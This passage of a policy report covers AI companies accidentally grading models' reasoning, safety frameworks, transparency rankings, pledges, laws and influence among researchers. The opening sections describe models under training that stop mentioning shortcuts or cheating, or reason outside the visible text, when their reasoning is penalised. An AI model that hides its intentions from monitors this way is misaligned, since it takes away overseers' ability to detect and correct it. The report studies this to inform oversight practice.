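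The 61% figure makes the model sound more secretive than the other figures do. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew by 26%, as the signs of cheating did, silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

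Anthropic's errors recurred and affected models that it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier, much smaller error in Opus 4.6 and a case in Opus 4 that apparently came from unclear priorities. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed that a few hours' work would have revealed the main error and that one person could have largely prevented it with a couple of weeks' work. One reader of the post argued that exposing the reasoning to the grader was harmless because the rewards for the affected tasks, such as office work, did not depend on the reasoning. Another replied that a grader that sees a model's plan to cheat will naturally mark it down.

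OpenAI built a system to detect when it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, found several such errors, and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. Results on OpenAI's standard test of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning had barely changed. But that test could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one attempt in a thousand and lost points only then, it might stop mentioning it while its overall score stayed the same. OpenAI added information to its post in response to the review, which is good evidence that outside reviewers can change what a company reports.

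Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Even well-informed outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was following the norm, so a company's reputation for following it depends mainly on what the company chooses to report. This makes rivalry less effective at spreading safety practices, because a company that searches carefully for its own mistakes and publishes them can look worse than one that never checks.

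The companies seem to have meant what they promised, so these lapses differ from surface compliance. But many teams build training tasks, and any one of them can expose the reasoning by mistake. A company can also follow the norm and still lose the benefit. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Redwood also warned against focusing too narrowly on accidental grading, because training a model to give acceptable answers can change its reasoning too.

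### Safety frameworks and what rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, the company names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and requires stronger protection once a model has it. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and described them in a report to the OECD as the basis of its framework.

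One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. A model that reached it would need extra security and a written argument that it was well enough aligned or monitored. One internal team tested Opus 4.5 against this threshold, another criticised the first team's report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the model had reached it. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule the ability out, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could do the job. They knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model.

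Companies' safety policies are more alike in how they structure thresholds than in which risks they cover. In October 2025, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, though the company tested its models for this risk. Google has thresholds for both cyberattacks and manipulation. These differences are consistent with Google adapting a general idea to its own concerns, and they make wholesale copying unlikely.

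It is less certain that Anthropic's example caused the others to act. OpenAI published only three months later, so its staff may have started before they saw Anthropic's policy. Governments were also asking companies about their plans. In September 2023, the British government asked Google DeepMind to describe its approach in seven areas of safety, according to the company's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). DeepMind published its framework days before an international summit in Seoul, where Google and other companies made public promises about safety. The timing suggests government pressure at least as much as imitation. Staff moves and private conversations may also have mattered, but they left no comparable record.

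Changes to a framework can be hard to follow from outside the company. In 2026, Anthropic changed a threshold for biological risk in version 3.3 of its policy. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this weakens the policy because the new threshold is harder for a model to reach. He also objects that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy. Since each company writes and revises its own thresholds, companies with very similar frameworks can still require different protection for the same ability.

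## Do pledges, rankings and laws keep companies reporting on safety?

A company that chooses what to report about safety can also stop reporting. Governments have tried to prevent this with public pledges and, more recently, laws, while academics have tried ranking companies by how much they disclose. Pledges and rankings have a few years of results, but it is still early to judge the laws.

### How the transparency index works

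The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities started in 2023, has run long enough to show a trend. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses. The researchers give each company a point for each of 100 indicators on which it has published enough about its leading model. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release.

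For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each indicator separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They then sent each company a draft, and the company could object or disclose more. This last stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

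### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell from 58 to 41 partly because the set of companies changed. The researchers dropped five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 and added four that averaged 21.5 in 2025. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
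| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | −6 |

Without Meta and Mistral, the average would have risen slightly, because the gains at IBM and Writer outweighed the smaller losses at the other five companies.

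The questions changed as well. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were revisions of old ones. Scoring also became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A harder test could explain a five-point drop at a company that had not changed.

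Mistral's fall is also hard to interpret because the company wrote its own report for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write one from public information. Reports by the researchers averaged 25 points and reports by companies averaged 54, partly because companies can add facts that outsiders can't find. Mistral's leading model was also no longer open-weight. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so its fall is harder to dismiss.

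Some of the decline is real. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave figures for the energy and carbon emissions of training. Neither did so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the researchers approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. All seven had also written one in 2024, so half of that year's participants did not return. A few of those may no longer have qualified, since the researchers left out companies with no new model in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

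### Late and missing safety reports

A company's total score is a poor measure of its safety reporting, because only ten of the indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. In 2025, OpenAI earned seven of those ten points and Meta earned one, although their totals were only four points apart. Most of the points OpenAI missed were on other indicators. For example, it disclosed almost nothing about its training data and computing power. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to withhold information about their data, but this need not affect what they publish about safety tests.

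Safety reporting was still patchy. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested its risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, its leading model. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated after customers had started using the model, which was too late for anyone to use it to object before the release, though researchers can still learn from it.

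Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have a commercial reason to report more on a model's abilities than on its risks. Good results on ability tests help to sell a model, while published risks could be used against the company in court. Developers on Hugging Face also write less about limitations than about training, even though they rarely face lawsuits, so legal risk cannot be the whole explanation.

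### Does being ranked change what companies disclose?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that rankings prompt companies to disclose more. It kept the indicators of the first edition but asked companies to write reports instead of having researchers search for the information. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been 14.2 points lower, at about 44.

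AI21 Labs published its first model card for its leading model during the process, and its score rose by 50 points. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. Other disclosures were easier for companies to make. Several gained points by explaining that they used no outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI gained a single point, for a clarification about detecting machine-written text.

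The index very probably caused many of these disclosures, since companies made them in reports they wrote for it. But this does not show that companies were reacting to a low rank. If they were, companies in the first edition should have scored much higher in 2024 than newcomers, which had no earlier result to improve on. The six newcomers averaged only one point less than the eight returning companies. Perhaps asking companies for the information was enough, or perhaps the newcomers had seen how the others were ranked and prepared. Open-weight models may also have raised the newcomers' average, since developers of such models tend to score higher, and three of the six newcomers had them, compared with three of the eight returning companies.

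An earlier case gives stronger evidence that public criticism can change what companies do. The three commercial face programs mentioned earlier, which did far worse on darker-skinned women, came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a year after the audit that found these gaps, all three companies had reduced them considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had gaps about as large as the other three had started with, which suggests that the audit led to the improvements. However, making a program more accurate also makes it a better product, while disclosing data sources may help a company's competitors or the people suing it.

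Big companies seem to aim for the middle of the rankings. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and they placed between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This explanation fits the 2025 results, but the researchers did not test it. Meta and OpenAI scored well above average in 2023, so if they are now content with the middle, that change is recent. The prospect of ranking last evidently did not motivate xAI or Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points and wrote no report.

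Customers may be more persuasive. The top three companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. In 2024, some developers told the researchers that they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. Rogers's theory would predict this, since disclosure gives these companies an advantage. Amazon is a partial exception, because it also sells its models to businesses but scored only 39.

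### The White House pledges of 2023

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests, and to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The government set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

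Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of them. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did best where the promise suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, and even OpenAI got no point for reporting limitations. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this, but the individual scores add up to 17%.)

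These figures measure what companies showed in public, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The figures can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them had no models that made either. The commitments were also often vague, and the two people who scored each indicator at first agreed on only 76% of the scores.

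It is also hard to tell whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, part of the 69% is work those companies would have done without the pledge.

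### The Seoul pledges of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a narrower promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to state the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

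This pledge was easier to check, because it only required checking whether a company had a framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with one in September 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories still have none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Excluding those two, 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, have a framework.

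The pledge probably led companies to publish their frameworks sooner. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which is consistent with companies rushing to meet the February deadline. But companies that already intended to write a framework had more reason to sign, and the EU was preparing to ask for one in its rules.

Most of the frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven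 scored zero on internal audits.

The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore do much better without inventing new practices, even if the full standard is too high for such a young field, as companies might object. Companies might also object that the standard comes from the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, which had earlier proposed the model framework behind the criteria.

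Some companies also weakened their promises later. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or less demanding without a clear justification. A company can have a good reason for such a change, for example when a test turns out not to measure what it should. But unless the company lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether they were justified. A company can also remove the difficult parts of its framework and still meet a pledge to publish one.

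### What the laws require

| Law | What companies must publish | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train the model | August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety protocol | From January 2027 |

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice written by 13 independent experts, or by other means. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They don't have to publish it, though the code encourages them to consider publishing some of this material. The law may therefore give regulators more information without much effect on what the public can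 read.

Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, seven signed the code in full and xAI signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney did not sign. The eight signatories scored 11 points more on average than the other five, but without IBM the gap would be about four points. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, think the code came too late to affect the scores.

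They do see the code's influence on what companies cover. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and the code lists it among the risks companies must consider. This would help explain why Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers manipulation at length. Anthropic also signed the code, and its card for Claude Opus 4.5 does not cover manipulation at length, but the company may do so in documents for the AI Office that the public cannot see.

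SB 53 relies more on publication. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so publishing the report weeks later would now break the law. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. That justification is close to the explanation that Stelling and colleagues found missing.

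California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine could give companies a reason to prefer vague wording, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to pause "as appropriate" than a promise to pause at a stated test score. A million dollars is also very little to a company with billions in revenue, which may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit.

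New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet.

The studies that scored companies all ended in 2025, before a regulator could fine anyone under these laws, so they cannot show how well companies comply. A future edition of the index could be a good test of one EU requirement, that every developer publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the code. In 2025, companies earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data and 25% for information about how people use their models, which the EU does not make them publish. If the data score rises much more than the usage score, the law is the likely reason.

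### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, though both signed the 2023 commitments.

The accord set no dates at first. In early December the White House published five deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

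- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, it hires an external auditor.
- By the same date, it announces a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

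Outsiders can check some of these more easily than most of the 2023 promises, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But none of the deadlines is for finishing the audit or publishing its findings, so a company could meet all five and tell the public nothing new about the safety of its models. The board meeting is only an aim. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that companies comply quickly with such promises, because hiring an auditor makes them look responsible without necessarily changing how anyone works.

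An external auditor could still matter more than another report, if the company gives the auditor enough access. Auditors can examine evidence that companies have good reasons not to publish, such as how they protect model weights. The study of the 2023 pledges found that most companies showed nothing on this. The accord may also become stricter, since the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

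### Pledges, rankings and laws compared

| | How many comply | How fully | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | All 16 companies, at least in part | 53% of indicators on average | Unknown, as the study covers one point in time |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | 12 of 20 published a framework | Median of 18% on a strict standard | Some companies weakened their frameworks |
| Transparency index | 14 of 19 companies wrote a report in 2024, and 7 of 23 in 2025 | Average of 58, then 41, out of 100 | Seven of nine companies scored lower by the next edition |
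| EU, California and New York laws | No count yet | Not yet measured | Too early to tell |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies signed | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Too early to tell |

The percentages come from different tests, so the 53% for the White House pledges does not mean companies took them more seriously than the Seoul ones. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with the nuclear industry.

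Pledges work best at getting companies to produce a specific document by a specific date. The Seoul pledge set a deadline for producing frameworks, and the number of frameworks tripled. Neither the Seoul pledge nor the White House one did much to make companies disclose things that were awkward or expensive, and companies that expected a promise to be difficult could choose not to sign. Laws should have their greatest advantage here, because they also bind companies that would never volunteer. DeepSeek and Midjourney signed neither pledge, but the EU's rules apply to them if they offer their models in the EU.

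Researchers who rank companies can ask about things that no company promised and no law requires, and in 2024 they obtained a good deal of new information. But rankings depend on companies' willingness to answer, which fell sharply within two years, and on researchers' willingness to keep asking. The 2025 edition took its team a year to produce. A law does not depend on companies' cooperation in the same way, but someone still has to read the reports, notice what is missing and be willing to impose a fine.

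## Whom do machine learning researchers listen to?

Laws and rankings act on companies, but individual researchers still make many decisions about safety, such as how carefully to document a dataset. Researchers who study the diffusion of new practices expect opinion leaders to influence those decisions. These are people whose judgement colleagues seek out and follow, whatever their formal rank. Medical researchers have tested the idea in two dozen randomised trials. The evidence from machine learning is much thinner, and mostly concerns what researchers read or believe rather than what they do.

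### How to find an opinion leader

Diffusion researchers use several methods:

- Naming by colleagues: the members of a group fill in a questionnaire about whose advice they value. The version most common in medicine asks who is knowledgeable, who is good at teaching and who treats others as equals. A leader is someone whom colleagues name for all three.
- Informants: a few people who know the group well say who is influential in it.
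- Self-report: people rate their own influence. This is cheap, but their colleagues may disagree.
- Observation: an outsider watches the group at work.
- Network position: researchers map who asks whom for advice and pick the people at the centre.

Different methods of identifying opinion leaders often pick out different people, and questionnaires only work if people answer them. Farley, Hanbury and Thompson (2014), in *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare*, sent a questionnaire to 695 staff at a mental health trust in the north of England. Only 84 answered the part about influential colleagues. Thirteen people got more than one nomination, and 3% of the staff had named any of those thirteen. Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of machine learning researchers, so claims about who leads opinion in the field usually rest on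 citations, job titles or numbers of followers.

Weiner and colleagues draw on Rogers's theory to describe how a respected colleague can settle people's doubts about an innovation. An opinion leader who has used it tells them informally how it went. They then form a favourable attitude towards it, decide to adopt it and start using it. This works only if they are free to decide, and a company researcher who wants to publish a model's faults may not be.

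This is why the theory favours trusted near-peers, respected people in a similar position, over famous figures. A colleague who has written three datasheets can say how long they took and whether any reviewer cared. A famous scientist may never have written one and is hard to reach with a question. Where people need to see several others adopt a practice first, a famous person also counts as only one of them. But a famous professor is also a close colleague to the students in the professor's own laboratory.

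### What the medical trials found

The trials test whether health workers follow recommended practice more often when local opinion leaders promote it. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has summarised them several times. According to Farley and colleagues, an earlier Cochrane review of 18 trials found a median rise of 12 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72.

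The update, by Flodgren and colleagues (2019), *Local opinion leaders*, covers 24 trials, 18 of which gave usable figures. Where they could, the reviewers adjusted for differences that existed before the trial. Suppose compliance goes from 40% to 60% in hospitals with opinion leaders and from 42% to 51% in hospitals without them. The adjusted rise is

(60 − 51) − (40 − 42) = 11 points

| Comparison | Trials | Median rise in compliance | Middle half of results |
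|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of leaders, against any alternative | 18 | 10.8 points | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Leaders alone, against nothing | 5 | 9.2 points | −0.3 to 15 |
| Leaders alone, against one other method | 2 | 13.8 points | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Leaders plus other methods, against the same methods alone | 5 | 7.1 points | −1.4 to 19 |
| Leaders plus other methods, against nothing | 10 | 10.3 points | 0.6 to 15.8 |

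The 7.1-point figure may be the best estimate of what the leaders themselves contributed, because both groups in those trials got the same lectures or feedback and only one group had leaders. But it comes from just five trials, and some of their results were negative.

Other ways of changing doctors' habits had smaller median effects than opinion leaders in separate Cochrane reviews: 5.6 percentage points for visits by an educator, 4.3 for checking doctors' work and telling them the results, and 2 for printed material. The reviews cover different trials, so they don't show that opinion leaders would do better in a direct comparison.

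It is unclear whether patients benefit. In one trial in Argentina and Uruguay, teams of three to six birth attendants promoted better care during labour, and serious bleeding after birth fell by 45%. But the trial combined the leaders with other measures, and most of the other trials that looked at patients' health found little or no difference. *‘It depends’* (Boaz, Baeza and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern across reviews of many methods, with small improvements in what health workers do and much less evidence of better health.

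It is also unclear how opinion leaders produce their effect. Flodgren and colleagues found that 16 of the 24 trials did not describe how often the leaders dealt with their colleagues. Weiner and colleagues note that many leaders gave lectures or sent out material, although the theory is about informal influence. A good lecture might have worked just as well if someone else had given it.

A leader's name alone may have little effect. In three trials, the leaders only signed summaries of evidence, which researchers faxed to doctors. Two found no effect, and the third also involved educating patients, which may explain its better result. One of the two that found no effect followed 480 heart patients in Alberta. Some of their doctors got only a diagram of the patient's arteries, some also got a page of unsigned advice, and others got the same page signed by local opinion leaders. Six months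 later, treatment with cholesterol-lowering drugs had improved for 50%, 54% and 60% of patients respectively. The signatures may have added six points, but in a trial of this size that could easily be chance.

None of the 24 trials chose leaders for their fame, so they can't show whether near-peers do better than celebrities. The closest comparison is an Ontario trial in which an expert lectured surgeons and pathologists on examining more lymph nodes in colon cancer. Local opinion leaders then reinforced the message in randomly chosen hospitals. Practice improved greatly in both groups, and the local leaders made little difference, perhaps because the lecture had left them little to add. Both groups heard the lecture, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement it caused, but the result is a reason not to dismiss outside experts.

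### Do the same people stay influential?

Doumit, Wright and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion leaders and changes over time*, repeated the Ontario survey that had identified those local leaders. In 2003, peers had named 16 surgeons and six pathologists as leaders on colorectal cancer. Two years later, they named four of those surgeons again and none of the pathologists.

The survey probably exaggerates how fast influence changes. Only about 40% of those surveyed replied each time, and one respondent could be enough to make someone a leader. Of the surgeons who replied in 2003, 44% did not reply in 2005, so any leader who depended on one of them would have dropped off the list. Nobody had checked whether the questionnaire gives consistent answers when repeated after a short time. The trial itself may also have reduced some leaders' influence. Doumit and colleagues cite earlier warnings that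 a leader who promotes a project too keenly can start to seem radical to colleagues. This is a problem for safety practices that go against a field's habits, since opinion leaders keep their credibility partly by respecting those habits.

The leaders' influence was also narrow. Of the 17 surgeons whom colleagues named as leaders on colorectal cancer in 2005, only five were also leaders on breast cancer. If machine learning is similar, a researcher whom everyone consults about training methods may have little influence on safety testing.

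### Two accounts with a large audience

Two people who post on X, formerly Twitter, as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki have an unusually large audience in machine learning. They mostly share other people's new papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collected more than 8,000 papers that the two had shared by October 2023 and tested whether these got more citations than similar papers.

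The researchers paired each shared paper with one from the same year and the same conference or journal. Both papers also had to fall into the same broad ranges for number of authors and the authors' citation records. Software then compared the titles and abstracts of eligible papers to find close matches in topic. About a quarter of the shared papers dropped out because they lacked data or a match.

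Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The abstract describes this as two to three times as many citations, but the ratios are 1.7 and 2.6.

Half of the papers had been online for less than a day when the accounts shared them, so the accounts were not simply picking papers that already had many citations. They could still have been picking better papers, so Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for the 13% of pairs that had them, and found no significant difference. To correct for hidden differences in quality, they also subtracted any advantage that shared papers had in these scores from their advantage in citations. Before this correction, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than an unshared one to be in the more-cited half. The correction reduced the effect,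 but it remained statistically significant.

The correction works only if reviewers notice the same qualities that attract citations. Someone who looks through new papers every day may be good at spotting useful tools or fashionable topics, which reviewers may give little credit for. Weissburg and colleagues also cite two randomised trials that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Those trials used accounts with far fewer followers, so they do not rule out an effect here.

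Even if sharing a paper doubles its citations, it may not change what anyone does. The study did not look at safety papers separately or check whether readers used what they had read about. In the Bass model, popular accounts probably raise p, the rate at which people adopt something after reading an announcement. Near-peers are more likely to affect q, the strength of imitation.

### Which introductions to AI risk do researchers like?

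Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford in 2022, tried more directly to find out what persuades machine learning researchers. In a pilot survey, Gates and a colleague showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The participants scored each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

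A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best overall. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in the AI safety community tend to like, came last. In comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and some disliked philosophical arguments and speculation.

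These results fit the near-peer theory fairly well. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman all work on machine learning, and Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, did not come first. But 28 people are too few to say much about the order. The texts also differed in both author and content, and separating the two effects would require showing people the same text under different names.

Readers can also like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt discussed AI risk very little until the last of his four posts, so readers may have liked them partly because they found less to object to. The score for the talk by Gates is also hard to interpret, because participants knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them.

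### The 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The topics included the argument that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they won't do exactly what their designers intended. Five to six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

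This is a lot for one conversation with a stranger. ChatGPT can't explain it, because OpenAI didn't release it until that November. But the interviews had no comparison group, and some participants may have answered out of politeness to the person who had interviewed and paid them. A lasting effect on beliefs could also be small, and a new action at work might not have been a safety practice.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the NeurIPS and ICML researchers agreed to take part, and thinks this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. The invitation did not mention AI safety, which made it less likely to attract people who already cared about the subject. At a response rate of 5%, 1,000 invitations would lead to 50 interviews. If the other figures held, about 25 people would report a lasting effect on their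 beliefs and seven or eight would do something new at work.

Gates was neither famous in the field nor a colleague of the participants, so the interviews are not really evidence about opinion leaders. They are more like the educators' visits in medicine. Weiner and colleagues treat these as a separate method, which works by getting people to think critically about the evidence and their own practice. A long private conversation may do this well no matter who leads it.

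Changing a researcher's beliefs was also easier than recruiting one. Of 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or an incentive.

### Did famous scientists' warnings change minds?

In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. Both then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people have a higher standing in the field than Bengio and Hinton. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for the research behind modern machine learning.

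No study seems to have measured whether these warnings changed what machine learning researchers believe or do. Comparing surveys of researchers' opinions from before and after 2023 can't settle this, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a few months of the warnings and could have changed opinions by themselves. Showing the warnings to a random half of a survey's participants would give better evidence, but only about opinions, and most researchers have probably already heard the warnings.

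The warnings may have made it more respectable to talk at work about extinction. But LeCun publicly dismissed such fears, so a researcher who wanted to follow an eminent scientist could choose either side. The one-sentence statement also included no specific action for researchers to take, so they could agree with all of it without changing their work.

In the clearest cases of personal influence on safety practices in machine learning, peers made a specific request. One such request led Connor Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, and another was the joint appeal on models' written reasoning. Neither case had a comparison group, and people are more likely to record a conversation that worked than one that did not.

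### How far the medical results carry over

The leaders in the medical trials mostly promoted practices that guidelines already recommended, so they only had to persuade colleagues to provide good care, not decide what it was. Machine learning has no comparable consensus on many safety practices, such as staged release and red-teaming.

Rogers's theory suggests that people rely on opinion leaders more when they are uncertain, so leaders could have more influence in machine learning than in medicine. They may not all use it in the same direction, however. Suppose the leaders in six out of ten laboratories favour a new safety test and raise its use by 11 points, while those in the other four oppose it and lower its use by 11. The average rise is then only

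0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 11 = 2.2 points

The medical results should carry over best to simple practices that few researchers dispute, such as listing the software a project needs or explaining how its data was split. One person can do these things without permission, and others can check them. A rise of 7 to 11 points is a reasonable guess for such practices, though nobody has tested it. The trials are a much poorer guide to decisions such as whether to delay a model's release, because a trusted colleague may persuade a researcher who has no say in the decision.

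## If most researchers approve of safety work, what keeps them from doing it?

Most researchers who answer surveys already want more work on safety, so they may not need much persuading that it matters. But people can approve of a practice for years without taking it up. The size of the gap between approval and practice depends on how many researchers really approve and how much safety work they already do.

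### What researchers say in surveys

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They contacted 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) responded. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59% thought research institutions should practise pre-publication review, which means seriously discussing the ethical implications of work before publishing it.

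Both questions were easy to agree with. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone can support that, and reviews by institutions, without being willing to delay their next paper by a month. An earlier survey, in 2016, found that 49% wanted safety to have a higher priority, but it defined safety differently, so the increase may not be real.

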